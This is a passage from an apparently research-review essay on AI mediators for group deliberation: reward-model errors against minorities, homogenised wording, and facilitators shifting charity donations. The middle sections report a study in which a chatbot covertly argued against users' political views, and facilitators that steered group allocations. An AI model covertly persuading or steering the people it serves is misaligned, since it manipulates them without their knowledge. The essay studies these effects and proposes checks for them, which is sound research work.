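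A judge this inaccurate can still detect an average difference across thousands of opinions if its errors don't depend on how unusual an opinion is. But they may well depend on this, because the judge saw fewer rare opinions in training and could be worse at recognising them in a summary. The comparison with randomly chosen opinions can't rule this out, since randomly chosen opinions are no harder to judge than the rest.

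The gap was also similar for all 18 models, which ranged from GPT-5 to one with only 0.6 billion parameters. This may mean that better models do not solve the problem, but the same judge rated every model's summaries, and a bias in that judge would produce the same pattern. Asking the people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries themselves could help show which explanation is right.

Low and colleagues had a different problem with automatic judges when they tested Habermolt, their website where AI agents deliberate for their users. A GPT model compared statements written by GPT and Gemini models, and win rates changed considerably depending on which model had written each statement. They then had one Gemini model write all the statements and added a second judge.

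### Equal votes and unequal predictions

Unlike errors in an automatic judge, which distort the evaluation, errors in a personalised reward model can change the statement itself. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, every member's vote counts equally, but the reward model predicts those votes. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the DeepMind researchers argue that the model must be equally accurate for everyone and meet a basic standard for each person. They compare misreading people's preferences to giving them a confusing ballot paper.

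Suppose five people are choosing among three statements about sugary drinks. Statement A supports a tax. Statement B supports a tax that pays for cheaper healthy food in poorer areas. Statement C opposes a tax and asks for clearer labels. The fifth person has written, "Folk round here can't afford another tax with nowt to show for it." They would accept a tax that paid for something useful locally, but the reward model treats the remark as opposition to both taxes and public spending.

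| Member | Actual ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| 4 | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| 5 | B, C, A | C, A, B |

B wins on the actual rankings, beating A by three votes to two and C by four to one. But A wins on the predicted rankings, beating both B and C by three to two. The voting rule treated everyone equally and the predictions were right for four of the five members, yet A, the option chosen using the predictions, is the fifth member's last choice.

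In the full procedure, the fifth member could object in the critique round, and B might still reach the real vote by winning another simulated election. But the same misreading could affect that election too.

Random errors would partly cancel out in a large group, but errors that mostly affect people with rare preferences would not. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven the errors can be by testing reward models on two datasets they had adapted to make some preferences rare. In the first, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support. In the second, it was three types of user, each making up 5% of the total. The models had to predict which of two replies a user preferred, so guessing would be right about half the time.

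| Percentage of correct predictions | Minority, first dataset | Majority, first dataset | Minority, second dataset | Majority, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, not personalised | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised model VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Personalised model GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Personalised model P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
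| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

An accuracy of 34% is worse than guessing. In a simulated election between two statements, a model with that accuracy would give a minority member's vote to the statement they liked less about two times in three. Personalisation did not reliably help. On the first dataset, two of the three existing personalised models were less accurate for the minority than the standard model. Overall accuracy on that dataset was above 80% for every model, which hid the problem.

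Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to training that adds up errors across all users, so common preferences dominate. Their method, PAFO, starts with a model trained on everyone and trains a specialist copy further on each minority's choices. It then trains one final model to reproduce the score differences from the specialist for each user's group. The final model doesn't need a label for a new user's group. It was more accurate for the minority than the other models in the table and no less accurate for the majority than P-RLHF, on which it builds. On the first dataset, however, a gap of 16 percentage points remained. A specialist for that minority reached 86.7% accuracy on its choices, so they were fairly predictable, but only 74.5% on the majority's.

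These figures may not apply to mediators. The researchers made some preferences rare on purpose, and the Habermas Machine's reward model has the advantage of access to each member's written opinion on the question. Developers could check by reporting the reward model's accuracy separately for majority and minority members.

Developers could also make equal accuracy part of the training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) does this by training a model to rank pairs of replies about equally accurately for each demographic group. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, people with rare preferences need not belong to any one demographic group. A model could be equally accurate for men and women and still be wrong about the few people in each group who hold an unusual view.

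The DeepMind researchers suggest using voting methods that are less sensitive to outliers and errors, but acknowledge that this would not fully correct a biased reward model. Such methods could also do harm if they treated an accurate prediction about someone with unusual views as an error.

### Protecting the worst-off member word by word

A system that chooses among finished drafts can protect a minority only if one of the drafts does. Blair and Larson instead apply the minimum rule during the writing, with a prompted copy of a language model standing in for each member. If πᵢ is the probability that member i's copy gives to the next word, the system looks for the statement a₁, …, a_L that maximises

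minᵢ [log πᵢ(a₁) + log πᵢ(a₂ | a₁) + … + log πᵢ(a_L | a₁, …, a_(L−1))]

The sum in brackets is higher when the whole statement is more probable for that member's copy. Taking the minimum focuses the search on the member with the lowest sum.

Choosing each word to be best for the worst-off member would encourage vagueness. If "higher" has a probability of 0.6 for one member and 0.05 for another, while "fair" has 0.2 for both, the rule would choose "fair". Blair and Larson therefore tried finite lookahead, which considers two options at each of the next four steps, or 16 continuations. It finds the continuation that is best for the worst-off member, adds only its first word, and repeats. A controversial phrase can then survive if a qualification soon after it makes the whole more acceptable. Their other method, beam search, keeps the four best partial statements at each step. The paper's formal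 guarantee of fairness covers neither search, only a related method that picks a statement by lottery.

Beam search had the best scores in the main experiment but did less well in another test, reported in the appendix. In that test, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions. Blair and Larson calculated each statement's perplexity for the worst-off member, once with Gemma and once with Meta's Llama. They also had GPT-4.1 rank the six methods' statements on behalf of each member, and recorded the worst rank each statement received. Lower is better on all three measures.

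| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank out of 6 (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 ordinary drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 ordinary drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 ordinary drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search came second when Gemma both wrote and scored the drafts, but fifth when Llama scored them. Finite lookahead came third on Gemma's scores and last on GPT-4.1's. Writing 50 ordinary drafts and keeping the best one beat both searches on every measure.

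A statement can score well on perplexity while contradicting the minority, as one printed example from the main experiment shows. When asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, two of the five group members said yes, but the beam search statement began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Beam search still had by far the best average score on this question, 3.22, compared with 8.57 for the best of four ordinary drafts (lower is better). The printed draft from that simpler method acknowledged both sides.

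Perplexity averages over every word, so one word that reverses the meaning has little effect on it. The beam search statement has 42 words. If "not" had a probability of 1% instead of 50% for a member who had said yes, the statement's perplexity for that member would be only about 10% higher. Fluent, predictable wording in the rest of the statement could easily offset that increase.

Blair and Larson did find that the copies responded to the right words. For example, a copy prompted with a vegetarian's profile shifted its probabilities most where "tofu" replaced "chicken". But the probability that someone would write a sentence is different from how strongly they would endorse it. People can accept a compromise they wouldn't have written, and reject a sentence that sounds like their own but reaches the opposite conclusion. This difference is consistent with the weak correlation with real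 people's ratings. Blair and Larson recommend that groups treat the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

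## Whether people's views and words become more alike

A minority view can disappear from a group's statement while the people who hold it still believe it, or because they stop believing it. The second isn't always a loss. Someone who opposed a lower speed limit might change their mind after learning that it would add only a minute to most journeys, and the group would then be more alike for a reason that person can give. But if five people all call for "a balanced approach" because a model offered them the phrase, they have become more alike without learning anything. Counting how many people agree isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

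### Wording, ideas and stance

People can become more alike in three ways, and each needs its own measurement:

- **Wording.** All five people write "a balanced approach". Researchers can count shared words and phrases.
- **Ideas.** All five argue from road deaths, and nobody mentions pollution any more. Researchers can extract the claims in each text and compare their meaning.
- **Stance.** All five now support the lower limit. A text may not show what its writer thinks, so researchers have to ask.

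People's wording, positions and reasons can each become more alike without the others doing so. Five people can use the same phrases to argue opposite sides, or support a lower limit for five different reasons. Closeness in meaning is also ambiguous, since, as *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) points out, a scientific paper can resemble others in its field and still be original.

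Researchers need a control group to tell whether a model made people's views more alike, because opinions often converge anyway. In one deliberation exercise that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, the spread of opinion narrowed on 40 of 44 questions among people who deliberated. But it widened on only one question in the control group. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, with or without a discussion.

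To find the cause of the change, researchers could look at its direction. They could ask the model the same question without giving it anyone's opinion, then check whether members moved towards its answer. If they did, and similar groups using a different model moved towards a different answer, the models' tendencies would be the likely cause. If members had good reasons for converging, they should be able to give those reasons, and the change should not depend much on which model they used.

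### Forty rounds of describing one shape

An experiment on how groups develop a shared description measured this kind of movement directly. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 24 players in each group, some of them people and the rest copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each of the 40 rounds had the same steps:

1. The system paired the players at random, without saying who was a person and who was a model.
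2. Both partners looked at a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces, and separately described it in one English sentence.
3. Each saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more when the score was higher.

The figure never changed, so the group could gradually settle on a way of describing it. The researchers varied the number of model agents and measured how similar the players' final descriptions were:

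| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Consensus rose slightly with a few agents, fell when agents made up a third or half of the group, and recovered when they made up most of it. With three agents, the agents seemed to move towards the people's starting descriptions more than people moved towards theirs, though three agents are too few to be sure. But when agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved significantly more towards the agents.

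When agents made up a third of the group, the researchers put their contribution to the final words at 60.7%, adjusted for the numbers of people and agents. They took the words that lasted through the final five rounds and counted who had used each one when it first began to spread. After the adjustment, 50% would mean that each agent contributed as much as each person, so 60.7% means that each agent contributed about one and a half times as much. On a similar measure for ideas, meaning what the descriptions were about, the agents' contribution was only about 36% at this point, but it reached 100% when they made up three-quarters of the group.

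The content of the descriptions changed too. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how far each description compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. The words also became more abstract, and descriptions of action disappeared. People in the group dominated by agents agreed less with its final description, even though they had helped the group settle on it.

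Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each proportion in the main experiment. By the end, most players in a group were writing nearly the same sentence, so comparing hundreds of sentences from two groups is close to comparing just two descriptions. Another group with three agents might have chosen something less vivid than a rabbit. The fall in consensus at one third is better supported, because two more groups with the same model and proportion but different instructions also had low consensus.

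### Why the agents' wording spread

The agents were copies of one model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than people's. The agents also changed their descriptions less, and in the first 20 rounds they adopted their partners' wording less than people did. A person who met a series of random partners would therefore hear similar geometric descriptions from the agents and varied ones from other people. Moving towards the agents' descriptions was an easy way to score better, so the agents didn't have to persuade anyone to do it.

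The researchers tested this explanation by changing the agents in groups where they made up a third of the players. Agents told to keep their own descriptions reduced consensus by a further 9.6%, but their influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, more than doubled. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence on ideas and no significant effect on consensus. With a smaller model, which couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, consensus was 0.725, about as high as in the group dominated by agents.

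In a questionnaire afterwards, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, and more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing. These tendencies conflict when a group has many agents, because the agents' wording then becomes the group's norm. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they thought an AI had written, though that group had only six people.

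The agents in this experiment named shapes as participants rather than mediating a political disagreement. The game paid people to match their partners, and they had no reason to care whether a figure was called a rabbit or a set of triangles, whereas someone who opposes a tax has a reason to resist changing their position. The players were also students at Chinese universities writing in English, which may have made them more willing to borrow a model's phrases. Because a mediator's drafts come from one model with a consistent style, group members' wording could still drift in a similar way, but this experiment can't show whether their views would change too.

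### Computer code that looks more alike

A study of computer code shows that people's work can become more alike in form while staying varied in substance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve data problems. The contests ran from 2019 to mid-2026, both before and after ChatGPT's release.

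Programmers' choice of "random seed" shows how far a habit can spread. They often set this arbitrary number so that others can reproduce their results. Many already chose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, but its use grew much faster after ChatGPT appeared. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42 at least once.

Burtch then compared programs within each contest in two ways. A count of words and short phrases in the code measured its surface form, and an embedding model made for searching code measured each program's purpose and method. To check that these measured different things, Burtch built test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The word count grouped the programs by variable names, while the embedding grouped them by method.

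After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest became more alike in form, with no significant change in approach. Most of the convergence was in routine matters such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm was not affected. Contestants who had competed before the release showed the same pattern, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

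The evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that form converged. When variety is measured by the average distance between programs, the margin of error for approach is wide enough to include a decline as fast as the one in form. A second measure, the number of independent directions in which the programs varied, shows a clearer difference between approach and form. Contests with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this association was about half as large as the one for form.

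Burtch attributes this to people specifying some choices and leaving others to the model. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm without mentioning variable names, so the model's usual names appear across contestants' code. If this is right, the effect on political writing would depend on what people leave out of their requests. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph against a sugar tax chooses the stance but leaves the reasons to the model, so people's reasons could become more alike as well as their wording. A mediator's users leave even more to the model, because it selects the arguments and writes the text.

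The incentives also differ, because Kaggle rewards people for finding a better method than everyone else, while a group trying to agree rewards them for finding common ground. The distinction between form and substance still applies to mediation, but the reassuring result about substance may not.

### Ideas and stances in assisted writing

Studies of prose have found a similar split. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the core content stayed the same while the writing became more uniform. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from a model, or with a model refining the explanations of their own metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when the model supplied the ideas. When it only refined the explanations, the metaphors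 stayed about as varied as without AI, but the metaphors and explanations taken together became more alike. Independent readers rated the metaphors with AI ideas as more creative, so each writer had a reason to use the method that made the metaphors more alike overall.

The effect on ideas can be small. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims and themes in essays by 247 people. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one chatbot, and 0.737 with two chatbots in different roles, such as one raising counterarguments and one checking the logic. The difference between one chatbot and two could be due to chance, but the result suggests developers may be able to avoid some of the narrowing.

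Models writing on their own show much less variety than people do. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by five models on 195 New York Times debates. Among the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The newspaper invited its contributors, probably in part for their different views, so their essays may have been more varied than those of ordinary writers. Asking the models for diverse essays increased their variety considerably, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people made.

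Assistance can also change a text's stance. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may already have had weaker opinions. Light users' essays were about as varied as those written without it.

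A second test avoided this problem by having models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written in 2021. The models moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only grammar. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, and the model's grammar edit reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

If members of a group use chatbots to write their opinions, a mediator may receive five fairly neutral paragraphs from people who disagree. The resulting group statement could then be easy to agree on even though nobody had changed their view.

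### Variety of opinion after discussion

Experiments that ask people for their opinions have had more mixed results. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where some people prepared for a group discussion with a chatbot, the gap between the two most extreme members narrowed during the discussion in every condition. On a seven-point scale, it narrowed by 0.37 points after an unrelated video, 0.45 after reflection alone and 0.56 after the chatbot. Because the gap narrowed about two-thirds as much after the video as after the chatbot, much of the convergence probably came from people talking to one another.

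One-to-one conversations with models did not make people's opinions more alike in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). In this study, 4,088 people in the United States each talked to one of six models, most of them about policies and the rest about travel. Among those who discussed policies, the spread of opinion increased by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, not significantly different from the change in the travel group. The spread had fallen in earlier deliberative polls, in which people studied and discussed the same policies together.

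Hewitt and colleagues also use those polls as a standard for good influence. The models tended to shift opinion on each policy in the same direction as the polls had. This is some evidence that people were responding to reasons, but the researchers caution that a model could produce similar shifts by other means.

AI participants may even make human contributions more varied. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, assigned 221 students to nine online discussions lasting four days. The average similarity between the students' own posts was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 when AI agents took part. Yet in the researchers' simulations, discussions among AI agents were less varied than human ones. One likely reason the students' posts became more varied is that the agents replied to them. Without agents, 63% of students received no reply, compared with 27% or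 21% with the two kinds of agent, and a reply can take a conversation in a new direction. There were only three discussions of each kind, so one unusual discussion could have affected the averages. These students were free to change the subject, unlike players in the description game, who earned money by matching.

A group can also become more alike because people who disagree leave it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 711 people discussed political topics in chat rooms and could move between them. When a model suggested messages based only on the user's own stance, people remained about as sorted by opinion as before. When its suggestions took the other members' perspectives into account, the rooms became more mixed. A mediator that keeps opponents talking could preserve a range of opinions within a group even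 if it persuades nobody.

None of these experiments tracked how varied people's opinions were for months after mediated discussion or assisted writing. Burtch's data cover several years, but they concern code. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month and found that their agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, but this does not show whether they became more like one another. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) notes that people can borrow from a model without becoming more alike, because each has had a different conversation with it.

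## Whether the model steers what a group decides

A model can change a group's decision without making its members' opinions more alike. Suppose the five people discussing speed limits are about to ask for a lower limit when a model's summary emphasizes one member's remark about enforcement. They ask for speed cameras instead, though nobody has changed their mind about the limit. Steering is a change in a group's decision that comes from the model rather than from the members' own views. To measure it, researchers need a baseline, which is what the same group would have decided without the model or with a different one.

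A group can't make the same decision afresh twice, so researchers randomly assign many groups to different conditions and compare their average decisions. A difference from the baseline doesn't always mean the model steered the groups. In the hiring task from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, groups with a model chose the right candidate more often, but the model didn't know who that was and could hardly have pushed them towards a favourite of its own. Giving two models the same written opinions is a clearer test, because the members' views can't explain any consistent difference between the statements the models write.

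Measures of agreement can't detect steering. Suppose two groups each divide a donation between charities for children, oceans and women. Everyone in the first group settles on 50%, 30% and 20%, and everyone in the second on 20%, 30% and 50%. Both groups agree perfectly, so they would get the same agreement score even if a model had caused the difference between their decisions.

### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

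*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports two experiments, run in November 2025, that measured both how much groups agreed and how they divided money among charities. In groups of three, 846 people took part, a few of them twice, and their decisions determined how the researchers split $7,200 among nine real charities. Each group completed three rounds, each with a different set of three charities. Members first divided the money privately, then discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it privately again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final divisions, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the real donation.

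The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two strategies with having no facilitator:

- The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out common ground. Its instructions told it not to suggest percentages or add ideas.
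- The principles-based facilitator had a list of six common problems, such as drifting off topic or leaving one member out, and was supposed to speak only when it noticed one.

Every group in the second experiment had each condition once, in random order.

| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement score during discussion | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
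| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither strategy raised agreement significantly more than discussion alone, and the three models in the first experiment did not differ significantly either. The agreement score may have hidden some changes because it compares how much members differ over each charity with how much all the percentages in the round vary. For example, three people who choose 30/35/35, 35/30/35 and 35/35/30 are never more than five points apart on any charity, but they score 0 out of 100.

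The fall in the women's charity's share was statistically significant with both strategies (p < 0.001). The researchers call this algorithmic steering, but they also say the result is exploratory, because they chose the number of groups in order to test for changes in agreement. They compared nine charities under two strategies, so any of 18 comparisons could have shown a difference by chance. A p-value below 0.001 is still impressive after allowing for that. Each charity came up only once per group, so each condition had only about 75 discussions of the women's charity. If the test counted the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the evidence, because they had just influenced one another. The test also compared final shares rather than changes from members' first choices, so some of the gap could have existed before the discussions began.

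If every round had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the women's charity only about $65. The same facilitator could shift far more money without anyone noticing if a city used it to divide a budget of $10 million.

### How a neutral facilitator might move money

The researchers' explanation is that facilitators repeat the splits people propose, and repetition makes an unusual proposal seem like a reasonable starting point. In one printed conversation from the first experiment, a member suggested giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another member had given everything to the animal charities but was willing to change. Gemini restated both suggestions, then asked the group to confirm giving each animal charity 50% and the orphans' charity nothing, and everyone agreed. But the first member had offered to accept that split before Gemini proposed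 it, and Gemini had asked whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans, so the group might well have agreed on that split on its own.

GPT-5 mini was more direct. In another conversation, before anyone had stated a preference, it offered three possible splits, one of them labelled as meeting urgent need, and a member picked that one. It then kept averaging the members' figures and asking them to accept the result. Near the end, a member wrote "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The model counted the 20 as 40, so its last proposal gave the rainforest charity 21% when the correct average was about 14%. Time ran out before anyone corrected it. A misreading like this can shift a group's decision even if the model's opinions are unbiased.

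In the second experiment, people may have moved some of the money away from the women's charity because they thought about it more carefully. The principles-based facilitator most often identified a lack of reasons or overly quick agreement as the problem, and it usually responded by checking whether members really agreed. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the results differed from the baseline than that the model caused the difference, rather than the members' own reconsidered views. It also can't show whether another model would have moved the money in the same direction, since both strategies used Gemini.

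Participants in the second experiment clearly preferred having a facilitator. Those who did often mentioned inclusion, saying for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Yet in rounds with a facilitator, messages were no more evenly spread among members, and members did not rate themselves as feeling more heard. Counting messages is a crude test, since a quiet member's single comment may decide the outcome. Liking the process does not protect people from being steered, because participants preferred having a facilitator even though it may have changed where their money went.

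People may also misjudge how much a model has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. The summaries influenced participants more than the reviews did about twice as often as participants ranked the summaries as more influential. Some people were influenced even by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Asking members whether they felt pressured therefore can't replace comparing their decisions.

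### Covert argument and open argument

A deliberate attempt to steer people is easier to study, because researchers know which way the model is trying to move them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned some people to a version that argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This version raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs. Others kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

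Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The effect of the covert argument could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points away from the position argued for to 3.7 points toward it.

Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never discussed it with the chatbot, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more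 biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

A mediator faces neither of these limits, because the members have come to discuss one question and each of them reads at least a paragraph about it. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present the topic either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This result is probably a better guide than the one-point figure to the effect of secretly giving a mediator slanted instructions, though reading a group statement is different from having a one-to-one conversation.

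### Influence without trying to persuade

Most mediators have no instruction to favour a side, but they can still influence people's views. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. When the model had no assigned stance, people moved towards "not far enough" by 0.37 points on an 11-point scale, compared with the control group. When it was instructed to hold that position, they moved by 0.96 points. Instructions to hold the opposite position moved them 0.38 points the other way.

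The model without a stance brought in new facts or examples in 73% of its conversations. People rated it about as persuasive as the versions with a stance, although the amount their opinions moved differed between versions. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments may have been easier to find on one side. A mediator that works only from members' opinions has less opportunity to add its own material, but it can still add some, as the Habermas Machine did when it proposed investing in voter turnout. It also always selects which arguments to stress.

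That choice can matter even when everything the model writes is true. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an exploratory study with 336 people, compared three chatbots that gave the same facts about US defence spending. One used pacifist values to favour cuts, one used economic conservatism to favour increases, and one was neutral. The two slanted chatbots moved people's preferred budgets in opposite directions. But about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became more committed to their original position, as did more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. In a divided group, a slanted statement could therefore push members apart while barely changing the group's average.

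These results suggest that a neutral instruction removes the largest source of influence but leaves a smaller one, which could still decide a close vote and would be hard to detect in a single group. The Habermas Machine's own test found no link between slanted statements and changes in stance, but it would not have detected a constant pull towards one answer.

### Members who exaggerate

Members can also use the model to steer one another. In the charity task, the group's decision was an average, so a member could gain by overstating a preference. If two members want to give a charity 20% and the third wants 50%, the honest average is 30%. The third member can raise it to about 47% by claiming to want 100%. (The task discouraged this somewhat, because a group that agreed less had less influence on the donation.)

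Using the median, or middle value, removes the advantage of exaggerating, because the median is 20% whether the third member asks for 50% or 100%. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same point about people who rate a model's replies from 0 to 10. A rater can raise the average by giving a 10 instead of their true rating, but can't bring the median closer to their true rating by misreporting it.

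The median creates a different problem when the parts of a decision have to fit together. If three members divide the money 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60, the median for each charity is 20%, which leaves 40% of the money unspent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves more generally that, for all but simple problems, no rule can at once accept every consistent set of judgements, always produce a consistent result, treat people equally, satisfy a condition of neutrality between issues, and be immune to misreporting.

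Exaggeration can affect written mediation in more ways. A member who sounds furious gets no extra votes in the Habermas Machine's simulated election, but their tone may affect how the system predicts those votes and what it drafts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses the system against a framework for democratic AI, warns that a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others. It also says the critique round may offer some protection, since members can object to a statement that goes too far. But the round could just as well reward whoever complains most, because the minority's weight in the text rose after the critiques.

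In the closest test, which used simulations based on opinions from the UK, Gudiño-Rosero found that ordinary consensus-writing models were widely vulnerable to participants who tried to manipulate them through their submissions, especially when opinion was closely divided. Added defences substantially reduced the problem. Someone who merely exaggerates is harder to screen out, because their text looks like any other strong opinion. A direct test would give people a real stake in the result, ask some of them privately what they would accept, and check whether those who overstated their views got more of what they wanted.

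### Checks for an organiser

An organiser can test a mediator by comparing it with other models. Members' opinions are already in writing, so two or three models can each draft a statement from them, several times to allow for random variation. If one model keeps recommending speed cameras and the others don't, the recommendation probably comes from the model. A facilitator is harder to test because the organiser would need to assign groups at random, and the charity experiment suggests that detecting even a five-point shift takes dozens of groups.

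Models may also share a bias, which swapping one for another would not reveal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found largely similar biases across model families when they edited people's posts, and asking the models for their opinions was not enough to predict those biases. Some groups should therefore work without any model, for comparison. To test a mediator, the organiser could also write two sets of opinions with arguments of similar strength, one with three people for a sugar tax and two against, and the other with two for and three against. A model that drafts a statement for the tax in both cases is favouring it.

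Blind comparison guards against people judging a statement by its source. Group members or outsiders read statements from different models, and ideally from a person, without knowing who wrote which. What they are asked matters as much as the blinding. Participants in the charity experiment saw only labels such as "Facilitator 1", yet their preferences did not reflect the shift in allocations. Evaluators could instead give readers the original opinions and ask them to mark every proposal that no member made and every objection that the statement omits.

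The organiser should also publish the system's goal and its exact instructions. The charity researchers did this, so readers can see that the models in the first experiment were told to move groups towards an exact split, which helps explain why GPT-5 mini kept pressing for numbers. Li and colleagues also published their chatbot's neutrality rules, which banned it from arguing for or against the policy. With the instructions, outsiders can rerun the system and notice if its answers later change. But they can't tell from the instructions what a model learned in training. The women's charity still received less with the summarising facilitator, which was told not to suggest percentages.

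Openness can help members who want to manipulate the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* notes that people may have less reason to vote insincerely if they don't know the voting rule or one another's preferences. But it compares relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security, because someone may find out anyway, and then only that person has the advantage.

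Warning members that a model may be biased is a weaker safeguard. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a short message describing a model as biased against people's own party reduced its persuasive effect by only 28%. Such a warning could also discredit a fair mediator, so an organiser who suspects bias would do better to test for it and publish the results.

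## What happens when one model mediates for many groups

A bias too small to matter in one group can matter a great deal when the same model serves a thousand. Suppose 1,000 groups each divide a budget, and each has its own independent mediator. The mediators' errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so many groups give a project several points more or less than they would have chosen by themselves. Across all the groups, these errors mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average error is only

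5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.16 points

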